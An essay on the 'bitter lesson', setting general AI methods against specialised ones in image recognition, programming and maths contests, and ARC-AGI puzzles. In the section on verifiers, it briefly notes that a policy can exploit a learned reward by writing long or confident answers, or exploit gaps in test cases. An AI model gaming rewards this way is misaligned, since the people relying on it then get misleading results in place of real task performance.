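| 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 87.5% |

When trained on 1.3 million images, the ResNets were several percentage points more accurate than the transformers, and the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one because it overfitted its training images. With 14 million images, the ResNets no longer led. With 303 million, the largest transformer was the most accurate, and it reached 88.6% after further training on larger images.

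A second experiment located the crossover more carefully by training models on random subsets of JFT-300M with identical settings. When a small transformer and a ResNet that needed about the same compute were compared, the ResNet did better with 9 million images and the transformer did better with 90 million. The same was true of a larger pair.

On the full collection, the transformers also used only a quarter to half as much compute as the ResNets to reach the same accuracy. One transformer reached 87.1% with about $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, while a ResNet used $3.3 \times 10^{21}$ to reach 87.2%. Brooks had expected that learning what convolution builds in would raise the computation by many orders of magnitude. In this experiment, it required more images instead, and few organisations outside Google had 303 million labelled images.

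Dosovitskiy and colleagues also put a small ResNet in front of the transformer, so that convolution processed the image first. This hybrid scored 84.9% with about $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, while a plain transformer scored 84.2% with twice as much compute. At about $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, both networks scored 87.1%. The built-in structure helped only at small scale, as one would expect from Sutton's argument.

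Transformers' lead over convolutional networks was smaller in accuracy than in compute. The best convolutional network, Noisy Student, had already reached 88.4% to 88.5% accuracy by training on ImageNet and on JFT images without their labels. Training it took 12,300 core-days on Google's chips, compared with 2,500 for the largest transformer.

### Better convolutional networks and better training

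Later work showed that the crossover depended on which convolutional network the transformer was compared with. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) argued that many earlier comparisons had used weak convolutional networks. They pretrained NFNets, a newer convolutional design, on about 4 billion labelled images and compared the results with those published for transformers. They estimated the transformers' training compute for the same chip.

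| Network | Type | Pretraining (core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

A change to the final training stage raised the NFNet to 90.4%. The researchers noted that NFNets run better on this chip than on others, so the match in compute may not hold elsewhere. They concluded that the result "reinforces the bitter lesson", because compute and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. Transformers overtook ResNets in the 2020 experiment, but this result weakens the interpretation that convolution's assumptions become a handicap at scale.

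*CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with attention. One version matched ViT-G/14's 90.45% accuracy, and a larger one reached 90.88% with about two-thirds of ViT-G/14's compute. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) updated a convolutional network step by step with design choices from transformers. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, competed with transformers on the major tests without using attention.

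The transformer's weakness on small data was also partly due to how it was trained. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) trained the 86-million-parameter Vision Transformer on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone, in 53 hours on one computer with eight graphics processors. The new training raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 83.1%, close to the 84.3% of EfficientNet-B7, a leading convolutional network trained on the same images.

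Most of the gain came from heavy augmentation, which means changing the training images at random. The program distorted colours and shapes, erased rectangles, and blended pairs of photographs along with their labels. Without the two blending techniques, accuracy in the first stage of training fell from 81.8% to 75.8%. Augmentation restores some of the knowledge that the architecture lacks. When people tell a program to shift, crop or recolour a photograph of a dog and keep the label, they use their own knowledge that the photograph still shows a dog, and they supply that knowledge through the data.

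Touvron and colleagues then trained the transformer on the answers of a trained convolutional network as well as on the labels. With a longer training run, this raised accuracy to 85.2%, above the 84.2% that the same architecture had reached after training on 303 million images. A transformer teacher with 81.8% accuracy produced a student with 81.9%, while a convolutional teacher with 81.7% produced one with 82.7%. Touvron and colleagues think the second student probably picked up some of convolution's inductive bias from its teacher.

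### Vision models of 2025 and 2026

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a much larger plain transformer, with about 7 billion parameters. It is one of the strongest general-purpose image models of this period. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), its training set was a curated collection of 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. The training used no labels. Instead, a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network that sees a different view of the same image. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student.

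Scaling up exposed a problem. In networks with more than about 300 million parameters, the vectors for individual patches became worse during long training runs, which harms tasks such as outlining objects. Siméoni and colleagues added another term to the loss, which they call Gram anchoring:

$$L_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top} \rVert^2$$

Each row of $X_S$ is the student's vector for one patch, scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ holds the vectors from an earlier version of the teacher. The product $XX^{\top}$ gives the similarity between every pair of patches. If two patches of sky had a similarity of 0.9 in the earlier network and 0.4 in the student, the term pushes the student's value back toward 0.9. The vectors can keep changing as long as their similarities stay about the same.

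Meta reported that the finished network, with its parameters frozen, beat specialised systems that had been trained further for each task. Out of 100, it scored 66.1 for finding objects in the COCO test and 63.0 for labelling every pixel in the ADE20K test. At recognising whole images, it only matched models trained on captioned pictures, such as Google's SigLIP 2, which was trained on more than 40 billion image–text pairs. Meta also used the same algorithm to train a version on satellite images.

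People contribute by choosing the images and designing the loss, which researchers are still revising. In a small transformer trained from scratch, the method in *CODI* (2026) scored 2.9 points higher than Gram anchoring on labelling pixels. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the effect of anchoring depended on the network's size and on which earlier network served as the reference. Convolution remains useful for smaller models, and Meta's release includes ConvNeXt networks that learned from the 7-billion-parameter transformer.

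### Twenty years of CVPR papers

These contests do not show whether researchers as a whole changed their methods. Yousefi and Collins sampled 200 papers a year from 2005 to 2024 from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and gave the titles and abstracts to three language models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model gave every paper five scores from 0 to 10 for how strongly its approach favored learning over engineering, search over hand-written rules of thumb, methods that scale with compute, general methods over specific ones, and basic mathematical principles over imitation of the brain.

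The scores for learning and for scaling with compute rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020. The score for search did not rise similarly. The total score explained 5% or less of the variation in citations in every year before 2015, 17% in 2015 and about 13% in each of the next two years. In 2017, a paper with one more point out of 50 had about 20% more citations on average. Yousefi and Collins conclude that the bitter lesson has become increasingly important in the field, but after 2017 the total score explained a smaller and uneven share of the variation, from 0.2% in 2021 to 9% in 2024.

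The study is good evidence that CVPR authors now describe their work in terms of learning and scale. It is weaker evidence for Sutton's claim that general methods perform better, because fashion also affects which papers get cited. No human experts checked the scores, and agreement between the three models was moderate to good on four questions and poor on the last. The instructions also listed "deep learning" as an example of a general method, so a paper could score well for using a neural network even if its architecture contained a great deal of hand-built knowledge.

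### The dispute over 3D

Many vision researchers build systems that turn photographs into an explicit three-dimensional model of a scene, such as a cloud of points or a mesh. Vincent Sitzmann, who leads an MIT research group that has worked on 3D methods, argues in *The Bitter Lesson of Computer Vision* that this step will become obsolete for robots and other machines that act in the world. In his view, researchers once split vision from robot control because learning both together was too hard, and they used 3D models to pass information from one to the other.

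He argues that even with a perfect 3D reconstruction of a room, a robot would still need an intelligent program to decide what to do with it, so the reconstruction is a preprocessing step that people designed. He expects networks that learn to map images directly to actions to develop whatever internal description they need. His main evidence is that a video-generating model from his group produced unseen views of rooms that looked far better than those from any 3D-based algorithm he had worked on. He accepts that engineers will still want 3D files to communicate with the machine.

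*The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), a reply from Brown University, disputes that 3D is a hand-made assumption. It argues that instruments can measure objects' shapes and positions, whereas a linguist's grammar is a human construction. It also distinguishes these physical properties from the formats in which people record them. Doctors treat a CT scan as raw data, although a computer reconstructs it from X-ray projections, and even an ordinary digital photograph involves some reconstruction from the camera's sensor. On this view, researchers can collect 3D measurements and apply general methods to them.

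The reply also suggests that models can learn from fewer examples when the data is 3D. Developers train image generators on billions of pictures, but they trained TRELLIS, which generates 3D objects, on fewer than a million examples. VGGT and DUSt3R, which reconstruct scenes from photographs, learned from 8 to 20 million pairs of images and point clouds. These systems do different jobs, so the numbers are not directly comparable, and the reply acknowledges that VGGT and DUSt3R also benefited from earlier training on 2D images.

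The argument about measurement answers the claim that 3D is an invention, but Sitzmann's objection does not depend on that claim. Edges in a photograph are also real and measurable, yet learned features still beat hand-written edge detectors. The question is whether a system with an explicit 3D step keeps its advantage as data grows. The Brown reply is most persuasive for skilled hand movements, where ordinary video from a single camera may not show the contact between fingers and object. A larger network cannot recover information that is missing from the data. Sitzmann himself writes that he knows of no clear demonstration that video models can easily become robot controllers. An experiment like the one from 2020 could help settle the matter by training robots on the same task with and without 3D data, using training sets of several sizes.

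## Programming and mathematics contests

In a programming contest, the organisers verify each contestant's program by running it on hidden test cases, within limits on time and memory. Contests also supply new problems every year and human scores for comparison. The 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) allowed an unusually direct test of specialisation, because OpenAI tried a contest-specific system on its problems and later a more general one.

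### OpenAI's specialised and general systems

DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) was the first AI system to do about as well as the typical human competitor in programming contests. It wrote up to a million candidate programs per problem, and a hand-designed procedure chose ten to submit. AlphaCode 2 (2023) solved nearly twice as many problems and ranked above about 85% of competitors on Codeforces, a website that hosts live contests.

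OpenAI's o1 (2024) learned through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and it could run its own code along the way. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI turned it into o1-ioi, a system for the 2024 IOI. The IOI is a contest for school students with six problems, each worth 100 points. Most points come from subtasks, which are easier versions of the problem, for example with smaller inputs. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best score on each subtask counts.

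OpenAI created o1-ioi by giving o1 additional reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. During the contest, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, and a procedure designed by OpenAI's engineers chose which to submit. The model also wrote programs to generate 256 random test inputs and others to check that the inputs were valid. The system ran every candidate on these inputs and grouped candidates with identical outputs. Correct programs always produce the same outputs, while wrong ones often fail in different ways, so programs in a large group are more likely to be correct.

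The system then ranked the clusters using a learned scoring function and penalties for errors. OpenAI tuned the weights by simulating contests on problems from earlier years. The system submitted programs for the hardest subtasks first. Once it had solved an easy subtask, it rejected programs for harder subtasks if their answers to the easy cases differed from those of the accepted solution.

With its selection procedure, o1-ioi earned 213 points, which placed it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 random candidates would have earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection procedure, the score would have been 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the system could not reliably recognise them.

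On Codeforces, OpenAI measured each step separately:

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a model without this reasoning training | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi: extra reinforcement learning on programming | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public examples | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

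Specialisation added 541 points to o1's rating. More than half of this gain came from the simplest step, discarding programs that failed the examples printed with the problem. The extra training added 134 points, and clustering and ranking added 122.

OpenAI's next model, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and had no selection procedure designed for programming. Its Codeforces rating was 510 points higher than that of the full o1-ioi system. Under the Codeforces formula, a competitor with that lead should finish ahead about 95% of the time. OpenAI then tested a later version of o3 on the 2024 IOI problems. The model wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute, meaning compute used while answering. They scored 395.64 points, well above the gold threshold.

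During training, o3 had learned to do some of the checking that engineers had designed for o1-ioi. It often wrote both a simple, slow program and a fast one, ran them on small random inputs and compared the answers. Suppose a problem asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The simple program tries every starting and ending point, but a list of 100,000 numbers has about 5 billion such pairs, so it would run out of time. The fast program reads the list only once, but it is easier to get wrong. A list of five numbers has only 15 pairs, so the simple program finishes quickly and is almost certainly correct. If the two answers differ, the fast program probably has a mistake.

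OpenAI concluded that o3's learned techniques had made the hand-engineered clustering and selection unnecessary. But the comparison does not show that specialisation is useless at equal compute, because o3 had used far more training compute than o1. The o3 version in the IOI test had also trained on more recent data and was tested after the contest, whereas o1-ioi competed live. OpenAI did not report how o3 would have scored with o1-ioi's selection procedure, or how a contest-specific system would have scored with o3's training compute.

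### General models in the contests of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, OpenAI entered the International Olympiad in Informatics without training a model for it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025), the company used several general reasoning models and a small amount of code that chose among their answers using another model and a simple rule. The main model had just earned a gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By OpenAI's account, the system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, under the same limits of five hours per session and 50 submissions.

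A month later, OpenAI's general models solved all 12 problems at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where the best human team solved 11. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that GPT-5, which was already on sale, solved 11 problems and an experimental model solved the remaining one on its ninth submission. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, including one that no human team had solved. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI researchers as saying that they "did not train any model specifically for the ICPC" and that the models could run code but had no internet access.

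These statements come from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot check them against the training data. OpenAI claims only that it did nothing extra for the IOI or the ICPC, which is a limited sense of "general". Developers train reasoning models on large numbers of programming and mathematics problems because these are easy to check, so contest problems are similar to the ones the models were trained on.

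By July 2026, the general systems had pulled ahead of the best human specialists. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, an OpenAI model with a small harness solved all five algorithm problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher describing the model as comparable to GPT-5.6. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI also won the heuristic division, in which contestants seek the best answer they can find to an open-ended problem. OpenAI had come second in that division a year earlier, and this time the organisers had chosen a problem that they expected to favour people.

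### NVIDIA's specialised system at IOI 2026

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that a model they had adapted at NVIDIA for programming contests scored 535.4 out of 600 on the August 2026 IOI problems. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the best human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 (People's Daily, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). NVIDIA ran the system during the contest under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access, but the run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it.

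NVIDIA started from two of its general Nemotron 3 models: Nano, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and Ultra, which uses 55 billion of its 550 billion. The researchers collected 22,000 past contest problems and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model from another company, write solutions with full reasoning. They trained Nano on 1.2 million of these solutions and Ultra on about 478,000. They then trained Nano further with reinforcement learning, which would have been too expensive for Ultra.

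At the contest, the models used a procedure called GenCorrect. In each round, a model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the system submits 10 that differ as much as possible. The official grader returns a score for each subtask. The model then receives these scores and the best programs so far, and writes up to 200 more. The procedure runs for five rounds in total, which uses up the 50 submissions.

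Ficek and colleagues measured the effect of each stage on the 2025 IOI problems, which they had excluded from training. Gold required 438.3 points.

| Stage | Nano | Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| General model, one program per problem | 130 | 273 |
| After training on DeepSeek's solutions, one program | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning, one program | 291 | – |
| First round of GenCorrect | 361 | 344 |
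| Fifth round of GenCorrect | 468 | 502 |

Nano gained 150 points from imitating a stronger model and only 11 from reinforcement learning. Ultra started much higher and gained only 31 points from imitation, but the four further rounds of feedback added 158. After its extra training, Nano scored higher with one program than the general version of Ultra, which has 18 times as many active parameters. As with Google's medical models, specialising was most useful for getting strong results from a small model.

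For the 2026 contest, NVIDIA switched to solutions written by another general model, GLM-5.2, which raised Ultra's single-program score on the 2025 problems from 50.7% to 59.4% of the points. The researchers then stored the model's numbers at lower precision, which made the model 3.7 times as fast but reduced its score to 52.8%. In the last round, the system generated 1,000 programs instead of 200 and chose among them by running them on test inputs the model had written, much as o1-ioi had done.

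These last changes may not have mattered much. In five runs after the contest, the standard version of GenCorrect averaged 521.72, only about 14 points below the live result. Its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, and at least one run fell short of the best human. The live system used up to 760 of NVIDIA's newest chips at once, or at most 7,600 chip-hours over two five-hour sessions. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that people and the system did not have equal resources.

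The result is weak evidence against general methods. NVIDIA's specialised model is a general transformer trained on the solutions of another general model, GLM-5.2, and most of its gain in the contest came from search with feedback. GLM-5.2 earned 66.0% of the points with one program per problem, more than the 59.4% earned by NVIDIA's model. Ficek and colleagues compared their final score with human scores but did not run the strongest general models on the 2026 problems.

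Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) tests commercial models on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) after the contest has ended. Each model gets a general-purpose coding agent, the problem statement and the sample cases. It can test its program without limit, but it gets no feedback from the official grader and submits only one program per problem. As of 29 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had both scored 100% of the points on three years of IOI problems, including those of 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 96.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 95.1%. At Argon's average price of $5.31 per problem, the six problems of one olympiad cost about $32.

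Vals AI says the developers trained these models before the 2026 problems came out. Outsiders cannot verify this, and a live run would be better evidence. If the claim is true, general models did better than NVIDIA's system within three months of the contest, with fewer submissions and less feedback.

### What a verifier supplies

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and a verifier can provide millions of rewards consistently and with little compute. The open example is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*. The researchers started from a pretrained model and trained a version called R1-Zero without any examples of human reasoning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), one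 rule checked whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known one or whether a program ran correctly, and another checked the format.

On AIME, a US mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from about 16% to 78% during training. Nobody had shown it how to reason about such problems, although its pretraining text contained plenty of mathematics. The reward did not measure style, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the researchers fixed this in R1 by also training it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. They used a reward learned from people's preferences only in a late stage, to train for helpfulness and harmlessness, which no rule can check.

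The order makes sense because a learned reward is easier to exploit than test cases. If the reward network overrates long or confident answers, the policy will learn to write them. Test cases don't reward length or confidence, although a program can still exploit gaps in them.

A verifier teaches most when the problems have the right difficulty. DeepSeek's training method compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same problem, as in the earlier example with 16 solutions. If all of them succeed or all of them fail, none differs from the average and the problem has no effect on the model. With a probability $p$ of success on each attempt, the chance that a group of 16 contains both successes and failures is

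$$1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is almost 100%, but at $p = 0.01$ it is about 15% and at $p = 0.001$ about 1.6%. Ficek and colleagues suggest this as one reason why reinforcement learning added so little to their Nano model. Another is that a program with up to 255,000 tokens of reasoning earns a single reward at the end, which does not show which reasoning steps helped. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the general version of Nano, 30 training steps raised its score only from 21.7% to 24.9%, while imitation had raised it to 46.7%. The teacher, however, probably got some of its skill from reinforcement learning with verifiers on a much larger scale.

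People still have to build the verifiers. NVIDIA's researchers accepted a problem only if its tests passed programs known to be correct and failed programs known to be wrong. Of their 22,000 problems, about 4,000 had test cases reliable enough for reinforcement learning, and 3,219 remained after the researchers removed those that took too long to check.

Errors in a verifier can also distort measurements of progress. To show that o3's skill extended beyond contests, OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, on which o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

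### Geometry and formal proof

Olympiad mathematics solutions are harder to check than programs because they are proofs that can run to several pages. The early successes came from systems that restricted the problem so that a computer could check each step.

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, handled only geometry. It combined a transformer with a symbolic engine, a program that applies rules of geometry to derive every fact that follows from the known ones. Many proofs need an extra point or line. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, one can draw a line from the midpoint of the third side to the opposite corner, which divides the triangle into two identical halves. The engine cannot add such points itself, so when it fails to find a proof, the transformer proposes one and the engine tries again.

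DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry's transformer from scratch on 100 million artificial examples, which it made by drawing random diagrams and letting a deduction engine derive facts from them. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, close to the average gold medallist's 25.9. The engine alone solved 14. DeepMind reported that the best earlier program, which used a method by the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsun, had solved 10.

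Wu's method, from the 1970s, turns geometry into algebra. Suppose A = (−1, 0) and B = (1, 0) are the ends of a circle's diameter and P = (x, y) is another point on the circle. Since P is on the circle, $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 0$. The lines from P to A and B are perpendicular if $(x+1)(x-1) + y^2 = 0$. Multiplying this out gives the circle's equation, so the angle at P is always a right angle. For harder theorems, the method eliminates one variable at a time until the conclusion either reduces to zero or leaves a remainder. It has no learned parameters and produces no readable proof.

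A few months after AlphaGeometry appeared, Shiven Sinha, Ameya Prabhu and colleagues tested Wu's method again on the same 30 problems. It solved 15 alone and 21 in combination with a symbolic engine like AlphaGeometry's, taking at most five minutes per problem on an ordinary laptop. The combination was hand-written, yet it solved only four fewer problems than AlphaGeometry, which was trained on 100 million examples. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry raised its total from 25 to 27. A learned method can look better than it is when the older alternative has not been tested properly, as happened in early comparisons of transformers with convolutional networks.

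Wu's method suits geometry because algebra can express nearly all of it exactly, but it doesn't help with problems about arranging objects or proving facts about whole numbers. For these, DeepMind built AlphaProof, which worked in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program checks each Lean proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the earlier ones, so correctness can be checked automatically, like the result of a chess game. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into Lean, which produced tens of millions of formal statements. It then trained AlphaProof with AlphaZero's algorithm, using proof steps in place of moves.

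At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three problems and a new version of AlphaGeometry solved one. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into Lean. The learning algorithm was general, but people had built most of the environment that made it work. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), a blog post by the coding-agent company Cline, reports that one problem took minutes and others up to three days, while human contestants had two sessions of 4.5 hours.

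### Proofs in ordinary language

A year later, general language models overtook this approach. At the 2025 IMO, an experimental OpenAI model read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools. It solved five of six problems for 35 points, enough for gold. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's researchers as saying that three former medallists had graded each proof and that the model was not specific to the IMO. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reports that a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think solved the same five problems for the same score. Google had prepared its model somewhat more for the contest by giving it a selection of good solutions to earlier mathematics problems and adding general advice on olympiad problems to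 its instructions.

In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei of OpenAI said that earlier reinforcement learning had concentrated on verifiable rewards, and that progress on tasks without them had persuaded the team to continue. He considered the proof language Lean too narrow because people can reason informally about much more of the world than they can formalise. His colleague Noam Brown, who had spent years on systems for poker and the board game Diplomacy, thought building another single-task system was a poor use of time. A core team of three prepared for the olympiad in about two months, using models and infrastructure that others at OpenAI had built.

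The team did not explain how it rewarded proofs that no program can check, so outsiders can't tell how much human grading or other expert help went into training. Brown also granted that narrow AI can far surpass general AI in some fields, and he expected general models to work well alongside formal tools such as Lean.

The medals may overstate that summer's progress. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that earlier models could already solve easy and medium problems at elite contests. In May, Google had announced that Deep Think had solved a medium-hard problem from the US olympiad. The 2025 IMO had five problems within reach of such systems and one extremely hard problem, so the results could not show whether the advance was small or fairly large. On the hard problem, OpenAI's model used a great deal of compute and then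 reported that it had no answer.

By July 2026, the IMO had become too easy to separate the best models. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. Xiaohongshu said that the IMO's organisers had graded its proofs and that nobody had intervened while the model worked. Deedy Das, an investor, said that four other systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, had also earned full marks when he tried them.

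Cline tested eight general models on the same problems to see how cheaply one could win gold. Gold required 29 points, and the median human contestant scored 16. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 for $3.23. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, scored 30 for $0.12, and Cline says DeepSeek had not trained it specifically for olympiads.

Cline's scores are probably too high. Other language models graded the proofs, and Cline kept each model's best result on each problem after several attempts, while the price covers only the best run. Official grading could easily erase a one-point margin over the gold threshold. These choices can't fully explain the change in cost, because two years earlier a specialised system had needed days of computing and hand-translated problems to win silver.

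## ARC-AGI puzzles

Olympiad problems resemble one another, so a general model can prepare for them by training on thousands of earlier ones. In 2019, François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a test designed to make such training much less useful. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills from limited experience and prior knowledge. His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of small visual puzzles, each with its own rule. ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, maintains the test and its two successors and runs yearly contests.

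Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, with cells in up to ten colours. The solver must work out the rule that turns inputs into outputs and apply it to a new input. The solver has two attempts, and every cell must be right. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects, direction and containment.

In one puzzle, each input grid contains shapes that a person might see as spaceships, with some coloured cells inside the hull near the exhaust. In the output, those cells move out of the hull to form a line extending forward from the ship's nose. The solver must work out from three examples what counts as a ship, which end is the front and which cells move. Several rules often fit the examples equally well, so success depends on choosing the one a person would find natural.

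### Hand-written operations and training at test time

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) traces the winning systems of the first public contest, in 2020, to program search. Their developers wrote a small language of grid operations, such as "rotate", "mirror" and "keep the largest shape". The computer then tried programs, which were chains of these operations, until one turned every example input into its output. If the rule was "keep the largest shape, then mirror it", the search would find it quickly.

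Longer rules take much more time to find because each added step multiplies the number of possible chains. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 chains of two steps, 100 million of four and a trillion of six. A computer that tests a million chains per second would finish the four-step chains in under two minutes and the six-step chains in about 12 days. The search also cannot solve a puzzle that requires an operation missing from the language.

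The leading systems of 2024 relied on training at test time instead. A network first trains on many ARC-style puzzles. When given a new puzzle, it trains briefly on that puzzle's own examples before answering. Because three examples are very few, the program creates more exercises from them. It can hide each example's output in turn and train the network to predict it from the other two, which makes three exercises. Rotating and reflecting the grids in all eight ways makes 24, and swapping colours makes thousands. Like the distorted photographs in image recognition, these copies rely on the human assumption that a rotated or recoloured puzzle still follows the same kind of rule. This is false for some puzzles, such as those in which objects fall downward.

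*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best contest score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. ARC Prize (2024) also ran a public track that allowed large commercial language models and a thousand times as much compute, but its scores stayed close to the contest's. Specialised systems therefore used compute far more efficiently at that point.

The general models caught up through reinforcement learning on reasoning. GPT-4o, which did not have this training, had scored about 5%. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024, which Chollet called "a genuine breakthrough". With about 1/172 of the test-time compute, the same model scored 75.7%.

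Some developers instead built very small systems, two of which won first and third place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has only about 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises its answer, scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. CompressARC, which has no pretraining and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, scored between 20% and 34%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, they scored about 8% and 4%, respectively.

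### ARC-AGI-2 and Land's system

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. Its designers removed puzzles that were vulnerable to brute-force search and tested the rest on about 400 people, and at least two people solved each puzzle. The released version of o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. Within 14 months, general models had passed 90%, though purpose-built systems led for part of that time.

| Date | System | Kind | Score | Cost per puzzle |
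|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | General model | 3.0% | – |
| Late 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | Purpose-built | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | General model | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | General model | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Dec 2025 | Poetiq | Purpose-built, around Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |
| Feb 2026 | Land | Purpose-built, around three general models | 72.9% | $38.99 |
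| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | General model | 84.6% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | General model | 92.5% | – |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | General model | 95.8% | – |

NVARC's score comes from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and its cost comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The figures for Opus 4.5 and Poetiq are from ARC Prize (2025), and the last two scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*. The contest and the commercial tests use different hidden sets of puzzles, though ARC Prize calibrates the sets to be equally hard.

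Johan Land, an independent researcher, wrote a program that used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 rather than a model he had trained himself. It asked them for up to 29 answers to each puzzle. Some requests presented the grids as rows of numbers, some presented them as a picture, and others asked for a Python program that would transform the grid. If the first eight answers largely agreed, the program stopped there. Otherwise it collected the rest and gave all of them, with the reasoning behind each, to three copies of GPT-5.2 acting as judges. Each judge gave two points to its first choice and one to its second, and the two grids with the most points became the system's two attempts.

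Using the three formats helped because the models failed on different puzzles in each. Land compared the formats on the 130 test grids for which he had all 29 answers. The models solved seven of these grids only in code, six only from pictures and two only from text. All 11 attempts in code failed on a puzzle whose rule resembled a magnifying lens, while seven of ten attempts from pictures solved it.

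Land's system gets most of its score from the models inside it. GPT-5.2, which wrote 21 of the 29 answers and did all the judging, scored 52.9% alone. The full system scored 20 points more at about 20 times the price. Failed calls to the AI companies' servers probably inflated that price, because the system cost $19.69 per puzzle when Land ran it himself on the public set.

That public run, which covers 167 test grids, shows roughly where the gain came from. The system solved 128 grids. Submitting the two most common answers for each grid would have solved 120. The judges' choices added seven, and one more came from an answer that a judge assembled from several wrong ones. At least one of the 29 answers was right for 144 grids. Most of the improvement over a single model therefore came from sampling many different answers, and the judging added about five percentage points. Land did not rerun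 the system with parts removed because each run cost about $2,400. He had also tuned the system on these same public puzzles.

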